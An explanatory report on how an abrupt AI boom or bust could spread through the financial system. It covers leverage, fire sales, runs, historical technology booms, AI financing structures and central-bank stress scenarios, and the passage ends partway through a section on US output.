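# Systemic risk from abrupt AI-driven disruption to financial and economic systems

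## What turns an economic shock into a systemic crisis?

Systemic risk is the risk that trouble spreads until the financial system can no longer provide payments, credit and insurance to the economy. The official definition goes back to *Guidance to Assess the Systemic Importance of Financial Institutions, Markets and Instruments* (2009), which the International Monetary Fund, the Bank for International Settlements and the Financial Stability Board wrote for the G20 governments after the 2008 crisis. The Systemic Risk Centre's *Systemic risk and endogenous risk* words the definition as two conditions: damage to some or all of the financial system disrupts financial services, and the disruption could seriously harm the real economy (production, jobs and incomes). A stock market crash in which investors lose heavily but banks keep lending and card payments keep clearing does not meet these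 conditions.

The US Federal Reserve regularly asks market contacts what could threaten financial stability. Half of them named AI in the spring of 2026, according to its *Financial Stability Report* (2026). By November the share had reached 87%, according to Reuters' *Fed’s Barr warns on AI risks to financial system* (2026). The contacts pointed to cyberattacks, complex AI-related financing and a slowdown in AI earnings that could pull down the whole stock market. Most such events would do limited harm unless something inside the financial system made the damage grow.

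### Shocks and amplifiers

A shock is the event that starts the trouble, such as a fall in share prices or a wave of job losses. Shocks are hard to predict, so the Federal Reserve concentrates on vulnerabilities, the existing weaknesses that supervisors can watch as they build up. It tracks four: asset prices that are high relative to economic fundamentals, heavy business and household debt, financial firms with too little capital for the assets they hold, and funding that investors can pull out at short notice. When a shock hits, these weaknesses can become amplifiers, which make the damage larger than the shock alone would cause.

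In *Artificial intelligence and systemic risk*, a study for the European Systemic Risk Board, Cecchetti, Lumsdaine and colleagues (2025) also identify two other sources of systemic risk, the web of contracts between financial firms and the reliance on very few suppliers for some services, such as the Visa and Mastercard networks. They explain that risk tends to build up because bank owners and managers take more of it than is good for society. Limited liability means owners can lose only what they put in, and deposit insurance gives depositors little reason to care how the bank invests.

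The institutions that matter here are banks, non-banks and central banks. Banks take deposits that customers can withdraw on demand, lend the money out for years, and run the accounts through which people pay one another. Non-banks are other firms that lend or invest, such as hedge funds, credit funds and insurers. In the United States, banks and credit unions held about $29 trillion of assets at the end of 2025, while mutual funds, insurers, hedge funds and securities dealers together held nearly $60 trillion on the Federal Reserve's latest figures. Banks also lend to non-banks. US banks had committed $2.6 trillion of credit to other financial firms, with private equity and private credit the largest group of borrowers. Central banks set short-term interest rates, run the payment systems that banks use among themselves, and lend cash to banks in an emergency. An emergency loan can carry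 a sound bank through a panic, but it does not replace capital that the bank has already lost.

### Leverage and fire sales

Capital, the owners' stake in a firm, is the firm's assets minus everything it owes, and it absorbs losses first. Leverage is assets divided by capital.

A firm with assets of 100 and debts of 95 has capital of 5 and leverage of 20. If the price of its assets falls by 2%, they are worth 98, the debts are still 95, and capital is down to 3. The fall has wiped out 40% of the owners' money and pushed leverage to almost 33. Lenders, regulators or the firm's own risk limits may not allow that, and new capital is hard to raise when many others are losing money too. So the firm sells assets to repay debt. To return to leverage of 20 with capital of 3, it has to reduce its assets to 60, which means selling 38.

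| Stage | Assets | Debt | Capital | Leverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the shock | 100 | 95 | 5 | 20 |
| After a 2% price fall | 98 | 95 | 3 | 32.7 |
| After selling 38 | 60 | 57 | 3 | 20 |

A firm with leverage *L* that loses an amount *D* on its assets must sell (*L* − 1) × *D* of them to restore its original leverage. With leverage of 20 and a loss of 2, it must sell 19 × 2 = 38. An investor with no debt has leverage of 1, so it doesn't have to sell anything. At leverage of 20, a 5% fall in asset prices wipes out the firm's capital.

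If 38 is a small amount in that market, the price hardly moves and the sale has no further effect. But if the usual buyers are also short of money, the price falls further and the sale becomes a fire sale, a forced sale that lowers prices and so forces others to sell.

Suppose the sale lowers the price by another 1%. A second firm holds 100 of the same asset on capital of 10, and its lenders allow leverage of up to 12.5. The original 2% fall left it with assets of 98 and capital of 8, or leverage of 12.25, so the shock alone would not have forced it to sell. After the further 1% fall, it has assets of about 97 and capital of about 7. Its leverage is close to 14, and it must sell about 9 to get back under the limit. The first firm must also sell again. The 60 it kept lose another 0.6, which reduces its capital to 2.4, and it has to sell about 11 more.

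Levered exchange-traded funds use borrowing or similar contracts to multiply the return on a basket of shares, and they trade daily to keep a fixed ratio of shares to investors' money. At a ratio of two to one, a fund holds 200 of shares for every 100 of investors' money. A 5% fall leaves 190 of shares and 90 of investors' money, so the fund sells 10 of shares to restore the ratio when prices are already falling. The Bank of England's July *Financial Stability Report* (2026) puts US funds of this type at around $200 billion, against around $15 trillion in ordinary exchange-traded share funds. Levered funds are still a small part of the market, but their holdings in AI-related shares have grown fast, and the Bank sees a similarity to the summer of 2024, when similar dynamics substantially amplified a sell-off.

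### Direct and common exposures

The second firm in the example had no dealings with the first but suffered because it owned the same asset. Economists call this a common exposure. Direct exposures run through contracts. If a bank lends to a fund and the fund fails, for example, the bank loses the loan. Cecchetti and colleagues describe two simple patterns. In a chain, each firm has claims on the next, and one default passes losses along the chain. In a hub with spokes, many small firms depend on one large firm and all come under stress when it does. Real networks are far more complex, so it is hard to know who would lose from a given failure. A firm may have no contract with the weak institution and still depend on it through a trading partner.

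Leverage can also carry losses between markets that have little else in common. Hedge fund leverage was at a record high in the Federal Reserve's May report, and funds use it in both shares and government bonds. A fund that loses heavily on AI shares may sell whatever it can sell quickly, including bonds. The Bank of England lists this link to government debt among the dangers of the recent rise in hedge fund borrowing. For banks, too, indirect exposure may matter more than direct exposure. The European Central Bank's November *Financial Stability Review* (2026) warns that a fall in AI-related assets could hurt euro area banks through their strong links with non-banks, even if the banks' own exposure is not material. It also describes those banks as well placed to absorb shocks, with ample cash reserves, spare capital and good profits.

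### Runs

In a run, depositors or investors rush to withdraw their money before others do. This can ruin a firm within a day, even if its assets were sound beforehand.

A hypothetical bank has deposits of 95 and capital of 5. It keeps 10 in cash and has lent out the other 90 to borrowers who are paying on time. If customers want 8 back, the bank pays from its cash. If they all want their money, it has to sell the loans quickly, and a buyer with no time to inspect them might offer 80% of their value, or 72. The bank can then pay out 82, so the depositors who withdraw first are repaid in full and those holding the last 13 get nothing. Even a depositor who is sure that the loans are good therefore has a reason to hurry, because other depositors might withdraw first. Deposit insurance removes that reason for the people it covers, but deposits above the insured limit remain a weak point. Fed governor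 Michael Barr has warned that AI agents may move deposits faster than banks can respond, according to EconoTimes' *Fed Warns AI Agents Could Speed Bank Runs as ECB Flags Market* (2026).

Non-banks have the same problem when they let investors withdraw money faster than they can sell their assets. In early 2026, some US business development companies, which are funds that lend to private firms, received many more withdrawal requests from investors who doubted the quality of the loans. According to the Federal Reserve, some of these funds limited withdrawals. A limit spares a fund from selling assets in haste, but it locks investors in and may prompt investors in other funds to withdraw while they can.

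### Large losses that stay contained

Whether a loss becomes systemic depends on who bears it. If shareholders without debts lose half their money, they will probably spend less, but they have no creditors who could force them to sell or rush to withdraw funds. The same percentage loss would bankrupt firms with leverage of 20, because it would equal ten times their equity.

Bank of England staff modelled a scenario in which investors lose faith in the productivity and profits they expected from AI, and US shares fall by 45% over six quarters. Credit spreads, the extra interest companies pay compared with governments, rise by 3.5 percentage points. UK output ends up 2.2 percentage points lower. Costlier credit accounts for about half of that fall and lower share prices for little more than a third. The downturn would be painful, but milder than the scenarios in the Bank's 2024 and 2025 stress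 tests, which calculated whether banks would survive a specified disaster. UK banks withstood both. The Bank concludes that a fall in share prices on its own would be unlikely to threaten UK financial stability directly.

That conclusion depends on the qualifier "on its own", because in the scenario the markets for US and UK government bonds keep working. The Bank says the consequences could have been more serious if those markets had come under pressure. It also lists what could make a real fall worse: the large share of a few AI companies in stock indices, the many investors who follow the same upward trend and would reverse together, and growing leverage. The result is good evidence that a very large loss can stay contained, but weaker evidence that a real fall would.

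### Why speed matters

Much of what protects the economy from a shock works slowly, while prices can fall in an afternoon. Banks rebuild capital mainly by keeping part of their profits, which the Federal Reserve describes as easier than raising money from outside. If a firm's capital drops from 5 to 3, and it earns 10% a year on its capital and pays no dividends, it needs more than five years to return to 5. Many loans run for years on terms the lender fixed at the start. People who lose an occupation need months or years to train for another.

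Two changes of the same size can have very different effects depending on how quickly they happen. Suppose AI makes some type of software company unprofitable. If that takes ten years, most of the loans to such companies fall due in the meantime, and lenders can refuse to renew them. If it takes one year, the lenders still hold nearly all the loans, and their own creditors are exposed to the losses too. A capability jump is a rise in what AI can do that is large and fast compared with the time institutions need to adapt, so the same advance would be an ordinary change if institutions adapted faster. The Bank of England notes that AI models have already progressed faster than many experts expected. Many loans and investments are still based on the older expectations.

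AI may also make the financial system react faster. In *Artificial intelligence and Financial Stability*, a speech to the European Central Bank's annual forum, Tobias Adrian (2026) of the International Monetary Fund said that AI can shorten the time between information, decision and action. Stock exchanges have circuit breakers, which halt trading after a sharp fall. Adrian fears that fast automated trading will spread to private and thinly traded assets, where such safeguards may work less well.

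### Success and disappointment

At the same forum, Torsten Slok, an economist at the investment firm Apollo, said that "if AI overdelivers, it will impact financial stability," and that the same is true if it underdelivers. Reuters' *AI hopes and fears dominate global central bank meet* (2026) explains both cases. If AI disappoints, the huge investment in it won't earn the returns investors expected. If AI succeeds on the most optimistic terms, machines could replace large numbers of people, household incomes would fall, and the resulting recession would also undermine the case for the investment.

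In *AI and Financial Stability*, Slok (2026) expects disappointment to act quickly, through share and bond prices, and success to act gradually, because earlier technologies of this breadth took a decade or more to work through the labour market. That history would be a poor guide if AI capabilities jumped. Investors can also react before the labour market does. Adrian observed that parts of the software industry have already sold off sharply, partly because AI may disrupt their business.

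Slok is also fairly calm about disappointment, because pension funds and insurers supply much of the money and cannot face overnight withdrawals as a bank can. Such funding makes a run less likely but does not reduce the loss, and Adrian points out that chips and data centres may become obsolete before the debt that paid for them falls due. AI can also succeed as a technology and still disappoint investors. Reuters reported that Tiff Macklem, governor of the Bank of Canada, reminded the forum that the internet "proved to be better than anybody imagined" and that the dotcom bubble still happened.

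From either starting point, trouble could reach the financial system in several ways. The value of AI companies and their debt could collapse, or established companies that AI has made obsolete could default. Job losses could cut spending and leave households unable to repay loans. Very fast growth could upset interest rates and government debt. AI agents could all trade or withdraw money at once, and cyberattacks or supplier failures could stop payments. More than one of these could happen at the same time. The Bank of England judged in July that, since December 2025, it had become more likely that several existing vulnerabilities would cause problems together.

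## Which earlier technology booms ended in financial crises?

The Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, lists four precedents for the AI boom in its *Annual Economic Report 2026*: US canals in the 1830s, British railways in the 1840s, electrification in the late 1920s and the dot-com boom of the late 1990s. Each began with a real technical advance, attracted more money than the advance could repay, and ended in a recession once investment fell. The damage varied widely. Eight US states defaulted after the canal boom, and thousands of US banks failed after the crash of 1929. The dot-com crash ruined many investors but caused no banking crisis.

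### Canals

New York State built the Erie Canal to open its western lands to settlement, with little hope of getting its money back. The canal proved very profitable, and other states copied it. *Canal Investment, 1815-1860* (Cranmer, 1960) estimated yearly spending from company and state accounts. US canal investment rose from $3.5 million in 1835 to $14.3 million in 1840, then fell to $1.0 million by 1843. Governments supplied almost 70% of the roughly $70 million invested in canals in this cycle. Private investors had little interest in a canal through empty country because profits would not come until people settled there.

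American states borrowed the money. Kim and Wallis (2005), in *The market for American state government bonds in Britain*, put total state debt at $81 million in 1835 and $198 million in 1841. The debt also paid for railways and banks. By 1841, foreigners, mainly in Britain, held about half of it.

Indiana, Illinois and Michigan had sold bonds on credit to investment banks. The states owed interest on the full amount from the start, while the banks paid for the bonds in instalments. In July 1839 one of these banks, the Morris Canal and Banking Company, stopped paying Indiana, and by autumn other banks had failed to pay Illinois and Michigan. Construction slowed or stopped. Land prices, which had been rising in expectation of the canals, then fell. This reduced property tax revenue, leaving the states with less income to pay interest on the bonds. Indiana defaulted in January 1841. By mid-1842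 seven more states and the Florida Territory had defaulted, and Mississippi and Florida had refused outright to repay.

Bonds lost value well before the last defaults. New York's bonds yielded an average of 3.3% in the New York market before 1837 and 6.9% between January 1840 and October 1841. When yields double, the price of a very long-dated bond falls by about half, and shorter-dated bonds fall less.

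The damage to banks is harder to blame on canals. Banks throughout the United States stopped exchanging their notes for gold and silver in the panic of May 1837, but canal investment was still growing then and did not peak until 1840. Tight credit and falling cotton prices brought on that panic, and state spending on canals and railways helped to end the recession that followed. The crisis linked to the canal boom came in October 1839. *What Caused the Crisis of 1839?* attributes it to the surge in state borrowing after 1836 and the collapse of the projects, and describes four years of deflation and depression afterwards. Estimates that Kim and Wallis cite suggest that prices fell much more than output.

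The panic of 1837 was a warning to lenders, yet *Sovereign Debt and Repudiation* shows that most of the debt the states later defaulted on was issued after it. When a market recovers quickly from a first scare, borrowers can therefore build up the debts that cause a more serious crisis.

### Railways and the dot-com boom

*Revolutionary road* puts British railway investment in the 1840s at 15–20% of GDP, and investment by American AI firms over the past four years at 3–4%. Both figures probably compare several years of investment with one year's GDP. Private shareholders supplied most of the railway money. They often paid only a deposit at first and owed the rest whenever the company called for it, so they could owe far more than they had paid. Share prices fell steeply after 1845, but companies kept calling for payment. In October 1847 a banking panic forced the government to let the Bank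 of England exceed its legal limit on issuing notes. Britain had also been paying out gold for imported grain after bad harvests, so the railways were only one cause of the panic.

In the dot-com boom, investors bought shares in internet companies while telecoms companies built the networks. Listed telecoms companies increased their annual investment from $47 billion in 1995 to $121 billion in 2000. When the sector crashed in 2002, only 2.7% of fibre-optic lines were in use. The Nasdaq share index lost more than three quarters of its value between March 2000 and October 2002. Some telecoms companies had borrowed heavily and went bankrupt, but shareholders bore most of the losses. The United States had a short recession in 2001, which its banks survived.

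Whether the AI boom is larger than earlier booms depends on the measure. The chart in the BIS report shows how many times each kind of investment multiplied from its own low point. For AI it uses the capital spending of a few companies, and for the railways it uses all investment in Great Britain. Spending by a few fast-growing companies can easily multiply faster than a whole country's investment, so the chart is evidence that the AI boom is very fast, but not that it is the largest. Semafor's *AI spending boom could end in global bust, report says* (2026) nevertheless took the report to show that AI had dwarfed the railways and the internet.

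### Bubbles with and without credit

The most obvious difference between the canal and dot-com busts is who had borrowed. In *Leveraged bubbles*, Jordà, Schularick and Taylor (2015) tested whether credit generally makes the difference. They assembled data on bank lending, share prices and house prices in 17 advanced economies from 1870 to 2013, with 2,139 yearly observations for shares and 1,855 for houses.

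In their study, a price counts as a bubble if, after adjusting for inflation, it rises more than one standard deviation above its trend in that country and then, from some point in the episode, falls by more than 15% over three years. The second condition excludes prices that rose fast and stayed high because the economy had improved. It also means nobody can identify a bubble by this definition until it has burst. When the researchers dropped this condition, their results changed little.

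They then followed output for five years from the start of each recession and estimated how far it fell short of its path in a recession without a bubble. The table gives an early version of the estimates, which covers 1870–2012 and does not adjust for other economic conditions.

| Bubble before the recession | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shares, low credit growth | +0.2% | −2.1% | −2.6% | −2.9% | −1.3% |
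| Shares, high credit growth | +0.1% | −1.6% | −3.5% | −4.4% | −4.1% |
| Housing, low credit growth | −0.3% | −1.2% | −2.7% | −3.1% | −2.0% |
| Housing, high credit growth | −0.8% | −5.0% | −6.8% | −8.0% | −8.2% |

By the fifth year after a share bubble with low credit growth, output is nearly as high as after an ordinary recession, and the remaining gap is too small to distinguish from chance. Output is still about 4% lower than after an ordinary recession if the share bubble came with high credit growth, and about 8% lower after a housing bubble with high credit growth. In the housing case, the lost output over the five years adds up to about 30% of one year's output.

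*Debt, equity, and differences among financial bubbles*, a summary by the US research group Equitable Growth, reports that share bubbles not fueled by credit make recessions statistically no worse. That is slightly too reassuring, because output in this version of the estimates is 2–3% lower in the second to fourth years, although the evidence for the third and fourth years is weak. The estimates are also averages over about 130 recessions, many of them from before deposit insurance.

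The study measures all bank lending to households and businesses, including loans that weren't spent on the assets in the bubble. So it shows that a crash does more harm after a general lending boom, which can happen without investors borrowing to finance the bubble. A technology boom funded from company profits could still end in a damaging crash if households and other businesses had borrowed too much during it.

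The data also leave out lending by non-banks, and Jordà and colleagues accept that the data therefore understate the credit boom before 2008. *Financing the AI boom* (Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees, 2026) describes AI companies moving from paying with their own cash flow to borrowing. Private credit funds are among the lenders, so the omission would matter more now.

### Falling prices without irrational investors

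Pástor and Veronesi (2009), in *Technological Revolutions and Stock Prices*, built a model in which share prices soar and collapse even though every investor is rational. People usually blame such crashes on irrational investors.

The model has a large old economy and a tiny new one made up of firms that use a new technology. Nobody knows how much the technology would change productivity if everyone used it. The initial best guess is zero, with a standard deviation of 4 percentage points a year. Switching the whole economy over would be irreversible, so it makes sense to try the technology on a small scale first and learn from the results.

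At this stage, uncertainty about growth raises the price of the new firms because growth compounds. A firm that grows by 5% a year for 20 years ends up 2.7 times as large. If it has an equal chance of growing by 0% or by 10% a year, it ends up either the same size or 6.7 times as large, which is 3.9 times on average. Investors don't demand a higher return for this risk because the new firms are a tiny part of their wealth.

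If the new firms then do well, investors expect higher profits from them, which pushes up their share prices. Investors also think it more likely that the whole economy will adopt the technology. If it does and the technology later disappoints, everybody will become poorer together, and investors can no longer avoid that risk by spreading their money. They demand a higher return for bearing it, which means paying less for the same expected profits. While adoption is still unlikely, the effect of higher expected profits is stronger and prices rise. As adoption approaches, the effect of the risk outweighs it and prices fall, even though the news about the technology is still good.

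In the formula for the new firms' prices, uncertainty enters the logarithm of the price as

½ × *A*² × *σ*² if the economy never adopts the technology, and

½ × *A*² × (1 − 2*γ*) × *σ*² once it has adopted it.

Here *σ*² is the remaining uncertainty about productivity, *A* increases with the time left for productivity to matter, and *γ* measures how much investors dislike risk. Pástor and Veronesi set *γ* at 4, so adoption changes the multiplier on *A*²*σ*² from +½ to −3½. With their other baseline numbers, the new firms' price at the moment of decision is about four fifths lower with adoption than without it, for the same expected profits.

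In 50,000 simulations of the model, the economy adopted the technology only about 2% of the time. In those cases the ratio of the new firms' market value to their book value rose and then fell by 2.9 on average, typically over five years. Investors in the model never expect such a fall, because they don't know which technologies will succeed. Historians study the technologies that succeeded, so they find a "bubble" each time. Some evidence from the dot-com years fits the model. Between 1997 and 2002 the volatility of the Nasdaq tripled, and its tendency to move with the rest of the market doubled. Share prices reached their low in 2002, and US productivity growth then accelerated.

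Gutierrez and Ready (2026), in *Technological Revolutions and Stock Prices Revisited*, reran the model with the original code and found that the collapse depends on the economy having only one chance to adopt the technology, on a date fixed in advance. Close to that date, a little good news can shift the prospect from no adoption to immediate adoption, so the risk to the whole economy jumps. If adoption can happen at any time, good news only brings it forward a little, so the risk builds gradually and share prices rise throughout. Pástor and Veronesi had also tested flexible timing, but they reported only the ratio of market value to book value, which falls because book value grows faster than the share price.

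The dot-com crash fits the model badly too. In the model, prices fall while profits are still improving, but Gutierrez and Ready find that the profitability of dot-com companies was dropping sharply. Among AI companies, profitability and share prices rose together up to the end of 2025, when the study's data stop. The model is still a good argument that a crash doesn't prove that earlier prices were irrational, but it probably doesn't explain the crash of 2000, which falling profits explain more simply.

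Rational companies may also overinvest. *The AI investment race* (2026), a BIS working paper, models companies that compete for a few dominant positions. Part of what each company gains by spending more is revenue taken from its rivals, so together they spend about 1.5 times what would be best for society. In this model, larger booms end in deeper busts because the equipment has few other uses and sells for little in a fire sale.

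### Where the precedents run out

Four booms are a small sample, and the BIS picked them as examples of booms that went bust, leaving out any that ended quietly. We therefore can't use them to estimate how often a surge of investment in a new technology ends in a recession. Institutions have also changed. The Second Bank of the United States lost its national charter in 1836, so the country had no central bank to lend to banks in the crisis of 1839, and the federal government did not insure deposits until after the bank failures of the early 1930s.

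A more basic limit is that all four episodes involved building too much. They help show what could happen if AI earns less than investors hoped, but offer little guidance on what would happen if AI worked so well that it quickly replaced skilled people. The BIS points out that earlier technologies of this breadth gave workers better tools, while AI competes directly with human thinking and may leave displaced workers fewer other tasks to move into. It adds that large-scale displacement has not happened so far. None of the four booms put large numbers of well-paid professionals out of work within a few years, so the loan losses of the 1840s or 2001 are no basis for estimating what would follow if that happened.

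People rather than machines made the important decisions in these earlier crises. A change in the price of American state bonds in New York took about two months to show up in London, and people in both cities decided whether to sell. The nearest thing to a precedent for a panic caused by machines is the flash crash of 2010, when automated trading helped drive US share prices down and back up within minutes. It was too brief to show how a longer episode would affect lending.

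## What happens if investment in AI disappoints?

Much of the value of an AI company's shares comes from profits that investors expect years from now, so the price can fall steeply while sales are still growing. A standard formula values a share at next year's payout to shareholders divided by *r* − *g*, where *r* is the yearly return that investors require and *g* is the rate at which they expect the payout to grow. If they require 8% and expect growth of 5%, a share that will pay $1 next year is worth about $33. If they come to expect growth of 4%, it is worth $25, a quarter less, even though next year's payout is still $1.

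If AI profits fall short of expectations, shareholders become poorer and spend less. Lenders who had counted on those profits charge higher interest, and companies that can no longer raise money cheaply cut their investment. Lower spending and investment reduce output, by an amount that depends largely on how much of the boom is financed by debt and who the lenders are.

### Share prices

AI companies made up about half the value of the S&P 500, the main index of large US companies, in June 2026, up from about a quarter in 2022, according to the Bank of England's July report. The Bank counts companies that AI-focused investment funds hold, so the total includes Alphabet, which also has a large advertising business. If these companies lost half their value and the rest held steady, the index would fall by about a quarter.

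If AI shares fell, other shares might fall too. On a measure that compares share prices with past earnings and with bond yields, US shares were close to their most expensive since the dot-com bubble. Even without the 30 shares most affected by AI, the index looked about as expensive as at any time since 2007.

The Bank lists several assumptions behind the profit forecasts for AI companies. There must be enough electricity, water and chips, most of which are made in East Asia, to build the data centres. Businesses must adopt AI on a large scale, but long tasks for AI agents use a lot of computing and may be too expensive. Even if AI can do the work, businesses may take years to trust it, which would delay revenue. Investors must also keep supplying money. AI developers, data-centre operators and chipmakers are one another's customers, so bad news about one group would probably lower the forecasts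 for the others.

### How companies finance the build-out

The hyperscalers, the largest data-centre operators, used to pay for construction mainly out of their own cash. The Bank of England counts Meta, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle as hyperscalers. In *Nervous Lenders Are Safe Lenders* (2026), Jason Furman, an economist who advised President Obama, calculates that the five biggest AI spenders put about half of the cash their businesses generated into capital spending in 2024, and 95% over the latest four quarters. He also cites figures showing that new borrowing paid for about 9% of this spending in 2024 and about a third in the year to mid-2026.

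The hyperscalers now have little spare cash, and their plans keep growing. In December 2025, analysts expected them to invest less than $600 billion in 2028. By July 2026, analysts expected more than $1 trillion, according to the Bank of England. Some of the money comes from selling shares. Alphabet raised just under $85 billion that way in the second quarter of 2026. New shares make a company safer because shareholders can't demand their money back. But the investment bank Morgan Stanley estimates that debt could supply more than half of the outside money for data centres between 2026 and 2028.

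The borrowing has also spread to riskier parts of the credit market. High-yield bonds are issued by companies with weak credit ratings. AI companies accounted for 41% of new US high-yield bonds in the first half of 2026, excluding those that only replaced older debt. At the end of 2025, they made up just 1% of an index of high-yield bonds. The OECD estimated that the share of private credit (loans from funds outside banks and public bond markets) that finances AI investment rose from 9% in 2024 to 34% in 2025.

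Estimates of the total differ widely because they count different things. The Bank of England's November figures come from Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). The Federal Reserve's come from Nick Lichtenberg's *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion* (2026) and EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Finds Nearly $1 Trillion in Bank AI Exposure* (2026).

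| Measure | Amount | Counted by |
|---|---|---|
| Bonds the hyperscalers will issue in 2026 (forecast) | over $305 billion | Bank of England |
| Debt issued for advanced computing, by October 2026 | over $680 billion | Federal Reserve |
| Outstanding public debt for advanced computing | over $1.1 trillion | Federal Reserve |
| Debt on the balance sheets of seven large technology companies | about $800 billion | Federal Reserve |
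| Leases not yet begun, guarantees and contract commitments of the same seven | over $3 trillion | Federal Reserve |
| Debts and off-balance-sheet commitments of the hyperscalers | over $4 trillion | Bank of England |

The amounts overlap, so adding them would count some debts twice. The seven companies are the five hyperscalers plus Nvidia and Broadcom, which design chips. The $305 billion of bonds is more than double the previous year's amount and about 8% of all the bonds that companies with good credit ratings will issue. Advanced computing accounts for about 31% of such borrowing by nonfinancial companies in the United States on the Federal Reserve's broader measure, compared with less than 6% in 2023.

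### Circular financing

In a circular deal, a supplier provides the money that its customer spends on the supplier's products. Suppose a chipmaker invests $10 billion in an AI developer, which spends all of it on chips that cost the chipmaker $3 billion to make. The chipmaker gets its $10 billion back and reports $10 billion in sales and $7 billion in gross profit. In effect, it has exchanged chips that cost it $3 billion for a stake in the developer.

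The chipmaker's stake in the developer keeps its value, and the orders continue, only if the developer finds enough paying customers. Otherwise the chipmaker loses the stake and next year's orders at the same time. Investors who valued the chipmaker on its $7 billion profit had relied on a customer that placed its orders with money the chipmaker had invested in it.

The ECB warns that circular financing makes real demand hard to judge. Furman replies that much of the build-out rests on genuine revenue growth. Both can be right, because a company may have many paying customers and still depend on its suppliers for the money to expand.

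Chipmakers also support their customers' loans by guaranteeing the chips' resale value. Suppose a lender advances $80 million against a set of chips, and the chipmaker guarantees that they will sell for at least $40 million. If the borrower defaults when $40 million is still due and the chips sell for only $15 million, the chipmaker pays the missing $25 million. Used chips are most likely to be that cheap when there are too many on the market, which is also when the chipmaker will be selling few new ones.

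### Borrowing off the balance sheet

A hyperscaler can get a data centre built without borrowing the money itself. For example, a developer sets up a special purpose vehicle, a company whose only business is one project. The vehicle has $1 billion of capital, borrows $9 billion and builds the data centre. The hyperscaler signs a lease to pay $1 billion a year for 15 years once the building opens. Lenders accept the deal because they trust the hyperscaler to pay, but the hyperscaler doesn't record the lease as debt on its balance sheet until the lease begins.

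If demand for AI disappoints, the hyperscaler owes rent for a building it doesn't need. If it gets out of the lease, the vehicle may default on its $9 billion of debt. Either loss would be hard to see in advance. The Federal Reserve says such arrangements can leave large technology companies more exposed to weaker companies than their balance sheets suggest.

The Federal Reserve's total of $3 trillion for the seven companies' commitments adds up future payments without discounting them, so it is not comparable with $3 trillion of debt. For example, at an interest rate of 6%, $9.7 billion today would cover $15 billion of rent spread evenly over 15 years. *How to Read an AI Headline* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) rebuilt the total from the companies' filings. Most of it consisted of the companies' own leases and orders, and guarantees for other companies made up about 4%. Nvidia's largest guarantee,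 of up to $105 billion for a data-centre campus in Ohio, pays out only if a tenant becomes insolvent or stops paying, and it shrinks over 20 years.

Guarantees make up a small share of the $3 trillion, so a chain of failures among guarantors is less likely than the total alone would imply. But companies are still bound by their own commitments, including take-or-pay contracts, which require the buyer to pay for an agreed amount even if it doesn't use it all. If AI investment disappointed, the large companies therefore couldn't cut all their spending at once. Their suppliers would keep some income for a while, and the companies would run down their cash.

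### Long debts and short-lived chips

Another weakness is a loan that lasts longer than the equipment it paid for. Suppose a company borrows $80 million to buy chips and repays $8 million a year for ten years. If newer chips make the old ones worthless after five years, the company still owes $40 million and has nothing left to rent out or sell. To stay in business it must borrow again for new chips, and lenders may refuse if they have lost faith in AI. A four-year loan would have been paid off before the chips lost their value, but the company would have had to repay $20 million a year.

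Most AI debt so far has paid for buildings rather than chips, and it usually runs for more than ten years, according to the Bank of England. Buildings outlast chips, but a data centre also loses value if it cannot support the latest chips. The risk that assets lose value before the debt is repaid may grow as companies borrow more for chips. JP Morgan estimates that AI chips may need over $2 trillion of funding over the next five years. Nobody knows how long the chips will stay useful. Shortages have kept older ones in demand, but rapid innovation could make them obsolete sooner.

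Furman finds it reassuring that the assets in the AI build-out do not last much longer than the debts that finance them, which lowers the risk of a run. The Bank is concerned about the opposite mismatch, where the asset wears out before the debt falls due. This can't cause a run on its own, but it increases the loss if the borrower defaults.

### Who would bear the losses

The largest US banks have close to $1 trillion of exposure to AI financing, according to the Federal Reserve's November report. EconoTimes lists the borrowers as large technology firms, data-centre developers, special purpose vehicles, private credit vehicles and utilities. The total is a poor guide to likely losses because it combines very safe borrowers with risky ones. The Federal Reserve still describes the banking system as sound and resilient, and it includes these exposures in its annual stress test.

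High-yield bond funds, life insurers, business development companies and other private credit vehicles hold the riskier debt. Banks lend to some of these, so they could suffer losses indirectly. Lichtenberg reports that Fed governor Michael Barr warned that opaque financing "can exacerbate selloffs when investor sentiment shifts", because nobody knows where the risk lies. An investor who can't tell which funds hold bad loans may sell their shares in all the funds.

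In its November review, the ECB attributes the opacity to AI companies owning stakes in one another and promising to buy from and finance one another. In its view, these companies' growing need for outside money links parts of the financial system that were previously more separate. The effects of disappointing news about how fast businesses adopt AI could therefore spread from shares to other assets and across countries. The ECB considers these weaknesses more pronounced in parts of the non-bank sector than in banks.

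### The Bank of England's scenario

The Bank of England's July scenario begins when investors in the United States lower their expectations of how much AI will add to productivity and profits. US shares fall by 45% over six quarters, corporate credit spreads rise by 350 basis points (3.5 percentage points), and the dollar weakens for a long time. UK output falls by 2.2 percentage points.

A 45% fall in the S&P 500 would be a broad crash. AI companies make up half of the index, so their shares would have to lose 90% of their value to cause that fall on their own. A fall of 60% in AI shares and 30% in all others would have the same result.

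Credit spreads account for about 1.1 percentage points of the lost UK output, share prices for about 0.8, and other influences for the remaining 0.3. UK share indices contain few AI companies, but British firms borrow in markets that follow global conditions. For example, a firm that earns £90 million a year before interest and owes £1 billion at 5% pays £50 million in interest and has £40 million left. If it has to renew the whole debt at 8.5%, its interest rises to £85 million and it has only £5 million left, so it will probably cancel investments that have nothing to do with AI.

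The Bank judged that UK banks could bear the scenario because they had already passed harsher stress tests. UK households and companies also had low debts by historical standards. The stock of AI debt was still modest at the start of 2026, which limited what lenders could lose, but the Bank said it was growing fast. The stress tests are good evidence that banks could survive a recession of this size, but weaker evidence about losses on AI loans, since the Bank says financial firms may not know the full extent of their exposure.

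The scenario assumes that UK and US government bond markets keep working even though government debt rises relative to GDP. Investors currently expect AI to raise growth and so help governments carry their debts. If they stopped expecting this, government bonds could fall along with AI shares, and selling by hedge funds could make the fall worse.

This assumption looked less safe by November, when the Bank of England reported that investors had become more worried about government debt and that bond yields were near two-decade highs in several advanced economies. Hedge funds had helped push up French yields by cutting their borrowing. But the UK government bond market worked well, and the trouble in France did not spread much.

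### Investment and consumer spending in the United States

Furman expects an AI bust to do only modest damage to US output. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, published in November 2026, he used the Federal Reserve's model of the US economy to estimate that the boom had so far raised GDP by about 0.6%, with about 0.3% coming from data-centre construction and the rest from the rise in share prices.

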